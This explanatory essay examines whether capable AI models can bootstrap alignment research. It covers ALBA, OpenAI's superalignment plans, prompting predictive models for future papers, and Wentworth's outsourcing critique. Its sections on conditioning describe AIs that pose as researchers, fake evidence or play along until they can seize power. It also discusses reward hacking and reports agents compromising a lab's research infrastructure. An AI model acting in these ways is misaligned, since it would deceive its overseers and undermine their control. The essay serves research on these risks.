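# Can Capable AI Models Be Used to Bootstrap Alignment Research?

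## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Bootstrapping alignment research is a proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Developers would use their current capable models to do much of the research on aligning stronger ones, then use those stronger models to help align their successors. Supporters doubt that human researchers can solve the whole problem unaided before much stronger systems arrive. The main objection is that people must still specify what they want from the research and recognise it when they get it. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each pursue a version of the proposal.

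### Alignment, capabilities and the making of a language model

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Such a system can still fail for lack of skill. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes two kinds of alignment in *An Alien Mind*. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, and value alignment concerns whether it holds to broad principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He sees generalization as the underlying difficulty, since developers train a model in some situations and then rely on it in others. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote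 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worried about future ones.

Capabilities are the things a system can do, such as writing a program, finding a flaw in a bank's software, or planning a week of experiments, regardless of what anyone uses them for. Capabilities work is research that increases them. It shares methods and hardware with alignment research, and an AI that can run experiments on a model's honesty can usually also run experiments on its speed. Automating one kind of research is therefore likely to automate much of the other.

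A language model starts as a predictor of human text. Developers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run it over a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the parameters come to encode a good deal about the world the text describes. Researchers who treat the network as an estimate of what text would come next call it a predictive model. They use "conditioning" to mean choosing the opening text so that the most likely continuation is useful.

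A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers likelier. In the classic recipe the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between answers. The objective, as EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) presents it to students at the Swiss university, is to find the parameters that maximize the expected reward:

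$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from a collection *D*, *y* is an answer that the model with parameters *θ* produces, and *r* is the score. Only *r* reflects what people wanted. If some worthless answers score well, training will make them more common, which researchers call reward hacking. The lecture calls this score-raising step "alignment", a narrower sense than Christiano's. A model can be aligned in the lecture's sense and still deceive people in any way that the reward model misses. Scores can still differ from what people wanted when an AI replaces the human judges. Pachocki describes current training in which an AI usually scores answers against a written specification or "constitution". He calls the method effective on average but brittle outside the situations that training covered.

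### From ALBA to the automated alignment researcher

The idea of using one AI system to align its successor is older than useful language models. In 2016 Christiano published ALBA, a scheme for training a series of agents. It begins with a weak agent whose work a person can judge directly. The person then splits hard questions into easier ones and gives them to many copies of that agent, so that the person and the copies together judge better than any single copy could. This group supplies the training signal for a stronger agent. Copies of the stronger agent then become the helpers, and the cycle repeats. Alignment should carry over as long as each group remains more capable than the agent it is training. A summary by MIRI (2018), a research institute that studies AI risk, treats ALBA and Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's later formulation, as one approach. An early objection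 was that "still aligned" may have no clear meaning for an agent that can act in situations its weaker predecessor could not reach, and Christiano had asked whether good behaviour in those situations can be defined.

ALBA uses AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but does not need them to have new ideas about alignment. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that AI systems contribute such ideas too. He borrowed the start-up term "minimal viable product" (MVP) for a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger ones. He reasoned that people can solve only a small share of all problems, and that this share may include building an alignment MVP but not finding a complete solution to alignment. The system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more things at once. It also need not be fully aligned,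 because research help requires no access to the open internet, and a model that leaves out much of what it knows is still useful if some of what it offers is right. Leike also thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let laboratories turn computing power, and hence money, into alignment progress.

Much of this depends on Leike's claim that judging an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one. If so, a laboratory can generate a hundred ideas with a model, or a million, and keep the best. He replied to doubters that if people cannot judge proposals even with AI help, then proposals by human researchers are stuck too, because nobody will know which to adopt. The reply has force, but it leaves out that human authors mostly make honest mistakes, whereas training a model on human approval pushes it to produce whatever wins approval. Leike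 conceded that a system close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. But he thought the automation of machine learning research was probably coming anyway, so an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace much.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* had already acknowledged that learning from human feedback assumes people can evaluate the work accurately, which is hard when it means finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The company's main remedy was recursive reward modeling, in which developers train models to help people evaluate other models on tasks too difficult for people to evaluate alone. This approach clearly resembles ALBA, and OpenAI listed iterated amplification among the techniques it wanted to use.

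In July 2023 OpenAI started a programme to pursue the idea. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike said on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would then ask this system to figure out how to align superintelligence, and he gave the deadline as mid-2027.

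OpenAI divided the work on the first automated researcher into three parts:

- a training method for tasks that people find difficult to evaluate, in which AI systems help judge other AI systems (scalable oversight) and researchers study how models extend that oversight to tasks nobody supervises;
- validation of the resulting model, through automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problematic internal workings;
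- a stress test, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

According to a footnote, success required a solution with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

The team lasted less than one of its four planned years, but work on its plan continued afterward. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

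### What the laboratories plan in 2026

OpenAI now intends to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern" that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The full researcher is meant to work on both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI justifies building it partly on the grounds that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. Alignment is now one use of a more general system, whereas OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated researcher specifically for alignment. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he adds that this does not make rapid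 acceleration the right collective choice.

The same September publication reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent here is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, Efosa Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models.

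Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep up. As evidence, it reports experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude found fixes for ten measured kinds of alignment failure.

Despite the goal and the date, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned AI that fully improves itself. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

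Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, is hardly more confident about the methods. He spoke as a private citizen in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating. Christiano invented ALBA ten years ago, and he is now counting on a form of bootstrapping whose crucial step nobody has yet written down.

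### Three kinds of help

"AI does alignment research" can mean several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. A model can write research, which may involve proposing an idea, drafting a proof, criticising an argument or producing a whole paper. It can forecast results, for example by estimating which of two untested training methods will make a model more honest. It can also run experiments by writing the code, launching the training, reading the results and choosing what to try next. An agent that does all of this by itself is an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

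People can test a forecast by running the experiment whose result it predicts. An experiment produces a number, and people have to check whether that number measures the right thing. Readers of a written argument have to judge whether it is sound, and may have no other way to check it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field by subject instead. Empirical work designs and runs experiments based on a given notion of what alignment aims for. Conceptual work improves the understanding of that aim and of how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Automating empirical alignment research takes largely the same skills as automating capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects it to happen without special effort. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable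 signal of progress. It may also matter most. Cotton-Barratt argues that anyone who automated it well would be approximately done, since the same systems could then prepare the other two kinds of work.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

The difference between those signals comes up throughout the debate. A crisp, or outcome-gradable, task is one whose result a machine can score against a fixed measure. Finding the key to a lock is an everyday example, because the lock either turns or does not. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and people also make systematic errors when judging the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Advising a friend on whether to leave a marriage is one such task. There is no agreed test of good advice, and if people tend to prefer advice that flatters them, asking a hundred of them will not cancel the error.

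A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the property we care about. A restaurant's star rating is a fairly good proxy for the quality of its food until the owner starts giving free desserts in return for five-star reviews.

Alignment research contains both kinds of task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose failures that already have public benchmarks, using MASK as a proxy for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). They contrast these with hard-to-supervise problems, such as scalable oversight or getting a model to report knowledge it does not volunteer. They argue that automation is comparatively safe on the benchmarked failures because an objective benchmark can show whether a fix works, whereas on the hard problems a human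 judge could miss an error.

That argument depends on the quality of the benchmark. Somebody had to decide what counts as deception and which questions would reveal it, and this was a fuzzy task. Cotton-Barratt therefore groups benchmark design with conceptual work, although the same researchers often do both conceptual and empirical work, and he says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. Pachocki observes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so laboratories could have plenty of automated experiments before they have much help deciding what to measure.

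### The argument in five premises

The full case for bootstrapping needs five things to be true. The sections that follow test them in turn.

1. The model has the knowledge that alignment requires, or can produce it. Its training text contains what people have written about alignment, and no complete solution is among those writings. The missing part has to come from new combinations of old ideas, from further training or from experiments.
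2. People can ask for it. They need a request whose correct fulfilment would really help. Someone who asks for a proof that a system is safe must first say what "safe" means.
3. People can get the model to report it faithfully. A network might encode the right answer and still output the answer that its readers expect.
4. People can recognise a right answer, alone or with AI assistance they have reason to trust.
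5. People can repeat the step safely and in time. Each generation of models has to help align the next one before that next generation is too capable to control, and before a competitor goes ahead without the work.

The premises depend on one another. If people could recognise right answers without fail, a model's evasions would do little harm beyond wasting computing power, because reviewers would reject the bad answers. Leike argued similarly in 2022 that rejecting good proposals is tolerable, since a laboratory can always generate more, but accepting a bad one is not. The less reliably people can recognise right answers, the more they must trust the model that produced the answer, and whether a model deserves that trust is the question alignment research is meant to settle. With a fixed benchmark, the proposal relies less on the fourth premise for the tasks the benchmark covers, but more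 on the second, because whoever picks the benchmark has to have asked for the right thing.

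## Asking a model trained on human writing for research nobody has written

The simplest version of the proposal is to type the opening of an excellent alignment paper, dated 2050, into a predictive model and read the continuation. The hope is that a model that predicts text well enough will produce the rest of the paper. Researchers took the idea seriously in 2022 and 2023, when the best language models were still close to pure predictors. Some of the problems they found remain, though the idea itself has faded.

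The idea rests on the view that a language model simulates whatever might have produced the text in front of it. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued this about OpenAI's GPT models in September 2022, as *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts. Theorists of the 2010s had expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions, and Janus argued that the GPT models were none of these. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post from July 2022, explains that this looked safer because a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, whereas an optimizer ranks them by how well they serve a goal. If someone prompts a predictor for a lot of paperclips, it describes a person buying them from a shop.

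### The prompt as evidence about its author

A predictive model assigns a probability p(c | x) to each continuation c of a prompt x. What comes next in a document depends heavily on who is writing it, so it helps to split this probability by source. Let s stand for whoever or whatever produced the document, such as a graduate student in 2021, a novelist, or a researcher in 2050. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_s p(c \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x), \qquad p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, p(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(x \mid s')\, p(s')}$$

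The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior p(s), how common each source is, by p(x | s), how often that source writes such an opening. The prompt is therefore evidence about its author. A network that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it computed the sum, though it need not do so explicitly.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the paper from 2050. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of one in a million to genuine documents from 2050 and nearly all the rest to documents by present-day authors. Suppose also that the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem, 2050" opens one in a thousand genuine 2050 documents and one in ten million present-day documents, which use it for a story, a joke or a forecast. The weight is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ for a 2050 author and about 10⁻⁷ for a present-day author. The heading makes a real 2050 author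 ten thousand times more probable, but that probability is still only about 1%, with the other 99% going to present-day authors writing as if it were 2050.

Better prediction does not help, because every training document was written before some cutoff date, and a model that learns this lowers its prior that a document is from 2050. If that prior falls to one in a hundred million, the future author's share of the probability drops to one in ten thousand. The model also gets better at imitating the present-day author, including that author's jargon, hedges and mistakes, but it still does not produce future research.

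*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the fullest treatment of the approach, reports signs of this in GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model produced text saying that unfortunately there is no single solution, as a paper with that title probably would today. The researchers then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center. This time the model produced text announcing a full solution, in the general terms of an introduction. The new heading had made a claim of success more likely, but the researchers could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a real solution.

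They also asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but its judgments were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They concluded only tentatively that GPT-3.5 treated text from the future as fiction.

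They suggest two remedies. Developers could train on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen, although it would mostly practise predicting a very short way ahead. Or they could label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a future label. In the example above, a label 10,000 times likelier on a real 2050 document than on a fake one would turn odds of 100 to 1 against into 100 to 1 in favour. The label is such strong evidence only if developers never mislabel their training data.

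### How much mimicry can buy

Suppose a remedy works, and the model really does predict writing from 2050. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that this creates the opposite problem. If AI is on course to take over the world before 2050, an accurate model will predict that. The most likely author of a "John Wentworth post from 2050" is then a superhuman AI posing as Wentworth, and it would write whatever helped its own takeover. A useful model has to generalize well beyond present-day writing, but not so well that it gets this part of the future right. Nobody knows how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

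Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. If the model assigns probability p to a good outcome, conditioning on that outcome requires log₂(1/p) bits of improvement over the expected course of events. A chance of 1 in 32 needs 5 bits, and one in a million needs about 20. At 20 bits, most of the worlds in which AI does not take over are probably ones where something strange happened, such as an asteroid impact that also stopped people from writing alignment papers. Wentworth concludes that mimicry provides only a few bits, so it works mainly when people are already close to a solution.

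The argument would not apply to a true simulation of researchers working for decades in a stable place where no AI could take over. A prompt cannot set up such a simulation, because it only selects among the texts that the model expects from the actual world. Wentworth still rates mimicry the best of the "dumb" alignment ideas. He thinks someone who faced a newly built human-level model and could not delay its release should prompt it for alignment research, starting with dates close to the present and reading each output before moving to later dates.

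Several commenters on the argument wanted to drop the distant date. Thousands of copies of today's best researchers, running in parallel, could propose ideas, criticise them and pass the promising ones to people. This seems to be the best of the replies, but it gives up on research from the future and instead produces more present-day research, faster. That is close to what Leike wanted from an alignment MVP. Another commenter suggested having the predicted researcher wake up on the same date repeatedly, with notes from all the previous days. The outside world then stays in the present, and developers can occasionally check the predictions against the real researcher.

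One commenter proposed asking the model for work by a researcher who has spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth answered that all the training text comes from one world. The text covers many years, so a model might learn how writing changes over time, but none of it was written in a world safe from AI takeover, not even the novels set in such a world.

Another objection was that a model can easily continue from some extremely improbable conditions, such as an exact record of a year's weather. One could condition on ordinary weather that happened to change turnout in a few key districts, which led to the election of politicians who regulate AI strictly. The commenter who suggested this also recognized that a run of such convenient weather might make a hidden planner the best explanation. Similarly, ten coins tossed at random have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of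 all landing heads up, but they are almost certain to be heads up if somebody arranged them that way.

### Worlds with time to think

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, had already tried to describe a safer world in the prompt. He assumed a model that stays accurate whatever it is conditioned on, and began with a simpler prompt that introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher. Even if Alice's answers score well on a benchmark, they could come from a capable and honest researcher, an overconfident one who got lucky, or an AI that is playing along until it can seize power. Adding 132 theorems with Alice's proofs makes the overconfident Alice less likely, but not the deceptive one. Jermyn also considered traps, such as a scenario in which a misaligned AI could easily take control. These might expose an Alice who acts on the opportunity, but not one who steers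 events subtly over a very long time.

Jermyn's more ambitious prompt describes a fictional history in which humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000, controls every chip with more than 10,000 transistors and spends 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and others spend another century checking it. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:". He would sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through proof checkers built in the real world.

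A commenter objected that the most likely explanation for such an improbable history might be that a deceptive AI took over and staged everything to get its writing read. Another doubted that any model would simulate two thousand years at all. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. The second objection seems more damaging for any model that someone might build, because a network that skips the history has to write the textbook from what it already knows, and so goes back to imitating present-day authors.

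Jermyn soon dropped the assumption that a model could handle an altered past, and allowed only conditions about events after its training data ends. Developers could still make modest requests, such as the next five years of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, with or without extra effort on the problems the developers consider most important. They could also ask what researchers five years from now will wish they had done. They could gain a little more time by adding a mild assumption, such as an American ban on exporting AI chip designs that sets back manufacturing by a few years. But they could not feed the results back in and ask for five more years, because five years of research appearing overnight would be strong evidence of a powerful AI. The restricted plan therefore suits alignment if it divides into many problems that people can work on in parallel,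 but offers little if alignment needs one long chain of insights, each building on the last.

### Why the predicted author should be human

Hubinger and colleagues base their whole approach on having the model predict people and never other AI systems. One reason is that GPT-3.5 ended a bland article on the future of AI by crediting "an AI writer". They expect the problem to grow as AI improves. In 1990 a brilliant game of chess was almost certainly played by a human, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Asking a model for better alignment research will likewise raise the probability it assigns to an AI author, and that AI may be misaligned and writing to manipulate the reader. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile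 superintelligence would write.

This argument implies a limit on how much anyone can safely ask for. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people fully solving alignment within a year, and 1 in 1,000 to a hidden, misaligned superintelligence that already exists and can fake any evidence. If someone conditions on a full solution appearing within the year, the probability that it came from the hidden AI is 10⁻³ / (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴), or about 91%. Any condition that people have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting will usually return the AI's writing. The method is therefore safest when misaligned AI is unlikely to begin with, but people also need it least in that case.

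They go through many ways to improve those odds:

- condition on events that slow AI down, such as destroyed chip factories, a solar flare, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to carry on working;
- train only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, and accept having less data;
- condition on every major laboratory having adopted a safer way to build AI, which requires some idea of what that way is;
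- remove AI-written text from the training data, although an AI could still manipulate people into writing what it wanted;
- split the research into many short predictions, although if each independently has a chance p of a deceptive author, one should expect to meet such an author after about 1/p of them;
- ask for less, and stop raising the demand once the quality of the answers stops improving.

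Even if all of this worked, the method could achieve at most what some group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Hubinger and colleagues hope this would be enough to align the next, stronger models, but they do not claim that the method would work indefinitely.

Some problems remain unsolved. A prediction can make itself true, as when a forecast of falling share prices makes investors sell, and a model might come to favour such predictions because they are accurate. A model might also give weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation run by some future AI. Conditioning cannot rule this out, because anything in the prompt could happen inside the simulation too. Hubinger and colleagues think fixing this would require tools for reading a network's internal workings. In practice, a careless user of the same model can also type the dangerous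 prompt on the first day it is available.

They nevertheless called conditioning the safest known way to get roughly human-level work out of such models. Prediction is a simple goal, so they thought training was less likely to produce a model that secretly pursued something else. Much of their analysis assumes a predictor with a coherent picture of the world, which GPT-3.5 plainly lacked. The simulation worry in particular seems remote from any system tested so far. The floor requires weaker assumptions, because it arises whenever a model assigns a higher probability to a hidden AI than to human work as the source of some result.

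### What the training text contains

Even a perfect prompt can draw only on what the model has learned, and few people have written about alignment. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. At the time, OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members. These headcounts only indirectly indicate how much text exists, but alignment research must be a tiny part of any general training dataset. Published papers also leave out most of the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them. One of Wentworth's commenters wanted to collect records of that process for models to learn from.

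There is far more writing about how AI systems behave, and much of it describes them behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how such writing affects a model trained on it. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text each, and varied what the text contained about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out discussion of AI and stories about sinister machines, which removed 9.3% of the main training data. The last two received ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, in which the AI behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

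The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One scenario is close to bootstrapping itself. The AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

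| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and the held-out questions show that the model had not just memorised the right answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because the extra stories of misaligned AI made no difference on the held-out questions. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 45% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave either.

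The benefit persisted after further training on good answers and people's preferences. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Training with good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

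This is about as direct a test of the predictive view as anyone has run. The instruction "You are an AI assistant" conditions the model's output on how AI assistants behave in the training text. The result also complicates the rule against AI authors, since other language models wrote all of the synthetic documents, including the ones that helped. But choosing between two actions in a short scenario is much easier than acting well over a long task. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe examples starts to misbehave more broadly. The study measured which action a model picks, and choosing better actions does not make the model better at alignment research.

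### After reinforcement learning

The arguments about prompts assume a predictor, but reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, whoever might have written them. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether the resulting model is still the old predictor under some condition, as if the reward were a very long prompt. They drew on a mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and others about training that also penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. If π₀ is the original model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best trained model is

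$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. β determines how much of the prior survives. With β = 1, scoring 3 points higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by about 20. With β = 0.1 the factor is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which outweighs almost any preference in the original text. Real training also departs from the formula. Models often settle on one high-scoring kind of answer and neglect others that are just as good.

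Hubinger and colleagues left the question open, but guessed that this later training mostly directs abilities a model already has. That guess looks weaker now. Leading laboratories commonly use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a machine can check, and recent models have proved mathematical conjectures that no person had proved. When training rewards correct proofs, a model can learn to favour a proof that no author in its training text would have written. Human performance is therefore no longer a ceiling for checkable work. Fake dates and invented histories also matter much less, although developers still use prediction itself, for instance to forecast experimental results.

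Much of the safety case disappeared along with the ceiling. It assumed that prediction was a simple goal and that the model would predict only human authors, but laboratories now build assistants that present themselves as AI and often let other AIs score their answers. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* had warned that reinforcement learning might turn a strong predictor directly into an optimizer. Even if it does not, developers cannot easily tell which condition a reward has imposed. A high helpfulness score is consistent with both a helpful AI and one pretending to be helpful.

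The argument about improbable requests still applies in another form. If people were very unlikely to find a solution, that is some evidence that something other than a person produced it. Similarly, a score that honest work rarely earns is some evidence of reward hacking. The training text also still influences the model after further training, at least of the kinds that Tice and colleagues tried. They did not test reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

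For the fuzzy tasks in alignment research, training on scores does not remove the original difficulty, because people or AI judges still have to supply the scores. While a pure predictor continues a paper dated 2050 as a present-day author would, a model trained on those scores will write the paper that present-day judges rate most highly, which may be no closer to a solution.

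## Knowing what to ask for

If a trained model writes the paper that its judges like best, the paper's usefulness depends heavily on what they asked for. Suppose a town wants fewer deaths on its roads. It may choose the wrong problem, paying engineers to redesign its busiest junction when most of the deaths happen on a bend outside town. It may choose the bend but have no precise question, because "make the bend safer" doesn't specify whether to focus on lorries or cyclists, or how much delay drivers will accept. Or it may lack a good criterion of success. If the council counts only reported accidents, a longer reporting form could lower the count by discouraging reports, without making the road safer.

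People who ask an AI for help with alignment can fail to see what they should ask for. They might ask how to stop a model from lying when the more likely danger is a model that sincerely expects to behave well and then does not. They might ask for honesty without deciding whether a misleading omission counts as a lie. They might also accept a high score on an honesty test from a model that has learned to recognise the test. A more capable AI would carry out these requests more skilfully, but they would still be the wrong requests.

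### The client in the sketch

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) considers the asker's ignorance the main obstacle to the proposal. He starts with a comedy sketch, *The Expert*, in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the job is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position.

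He argues that people who cannot do a piece of intellectual work themselves usually do not know what they need, which questions to ask or which requests make sense. A well-meaning expert then has to guess, and may guess right, add some harmless extras to satisfy the client, or solve a problem the client does not have. A less scrupulous expert delivers something that looks right and hides the faults.

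A client and an expert may also each wrongly believe they have understood the other. In Wentworth's main example, a GPT model proposes an action, and someone asks it, "will we be happy with the outcomes?" The model produces whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text comes next and is not trying to deceive anyone. The colleague's boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy. Neither has noticed that the answer has no particular connection to whether they will be happy.

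Wentworth guessed that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler. The example is dated, since developers now train models to answer questions as well as to continue text. But a model trained on people's ratings may still give a reassuring answer only because raters like it.

Looking for a better expert does not solve the client's problem, because recognising an expert takes some expertise. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that American cars were ugly because the people running the car companies had bad taste and could not tell which designers were good. The same problem arises with an AI when people choose which behaviour to prompt for or reward. Raters who cannot distinguish expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense will reward some of each.

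All this is hard to repair because the client does not see the failure. Engineers normally cope with ignorance by building something, watching it go wrong and fixing it. Repeated attempts do not help a client who cannot tell that anything is wrong. Wentworth concludes that most proposals for using AI on alignment improve the wrong side of the exchange. They make the AI a better or less deceptive expert but leave the client as ignorant as before.

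He considers better interfaces as a partial remedy. In a story he retells, pilots of one aircraft used to retract the landing gear by accident as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever and right beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. A chat window could similarly remind users that they are reading a network's output and not a colleague's considered opinion. But somebody had to know which mistake the pilots were making. The designer of an interface for alignment research likewise needs to know which mistakes its users will make, and that again takes expertise in alignment.

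He therefore argues that people who hope to outsource alignment should study it themselves, especially the hard parts that concern systems much smarter than people. He does not expect anyone to master these in time, since no such system exists to test ideas on. But even partial understanding helps. The boss in the example would have been somewhat more likely to catch the error after thinking a little about ways an AI can fail other than by deceiving people.

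### People buy work they could not do

Readers of the essay objected that its argument proves too much, since people pay others for intellectual work all the time, and most office jobs consist of it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, and the head of Boeing could not design an aircraft. One commenter's explanation was that it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

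Wentworth answered that this is rarely why outsourcing succeeds when the customer is not an expert. More often the product is fairly standard, and experts can tell when other experts get it wrong. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. Wentworth said the test for a leader is whether they could do any single piece of the non-standard work. He thought Steve Jobs basically could and Cook could not. He guessed that because Boeing has no one like Jobs, its aircraft are far worse than they could be.

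He gave no evidence for that guess, which also supports much of the other side's case, because a mediocre aircraft still flies. An airline also has a record of its fuel bills and accidents, but people have no comparable record for an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

Software offers a case in between. Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, and the result was a mess. A commenter pointed out that non-programmers can notice when an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, and his uncle had noticed the problems. But his uncle could not tell which developer would do better, could not afford to buy an app from each until one turned out well, and probably did not realise how much better the app could have been. A laboratory with a capable model can make far more attempts than the uncle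 could, but it still has to notice that the first one failed.

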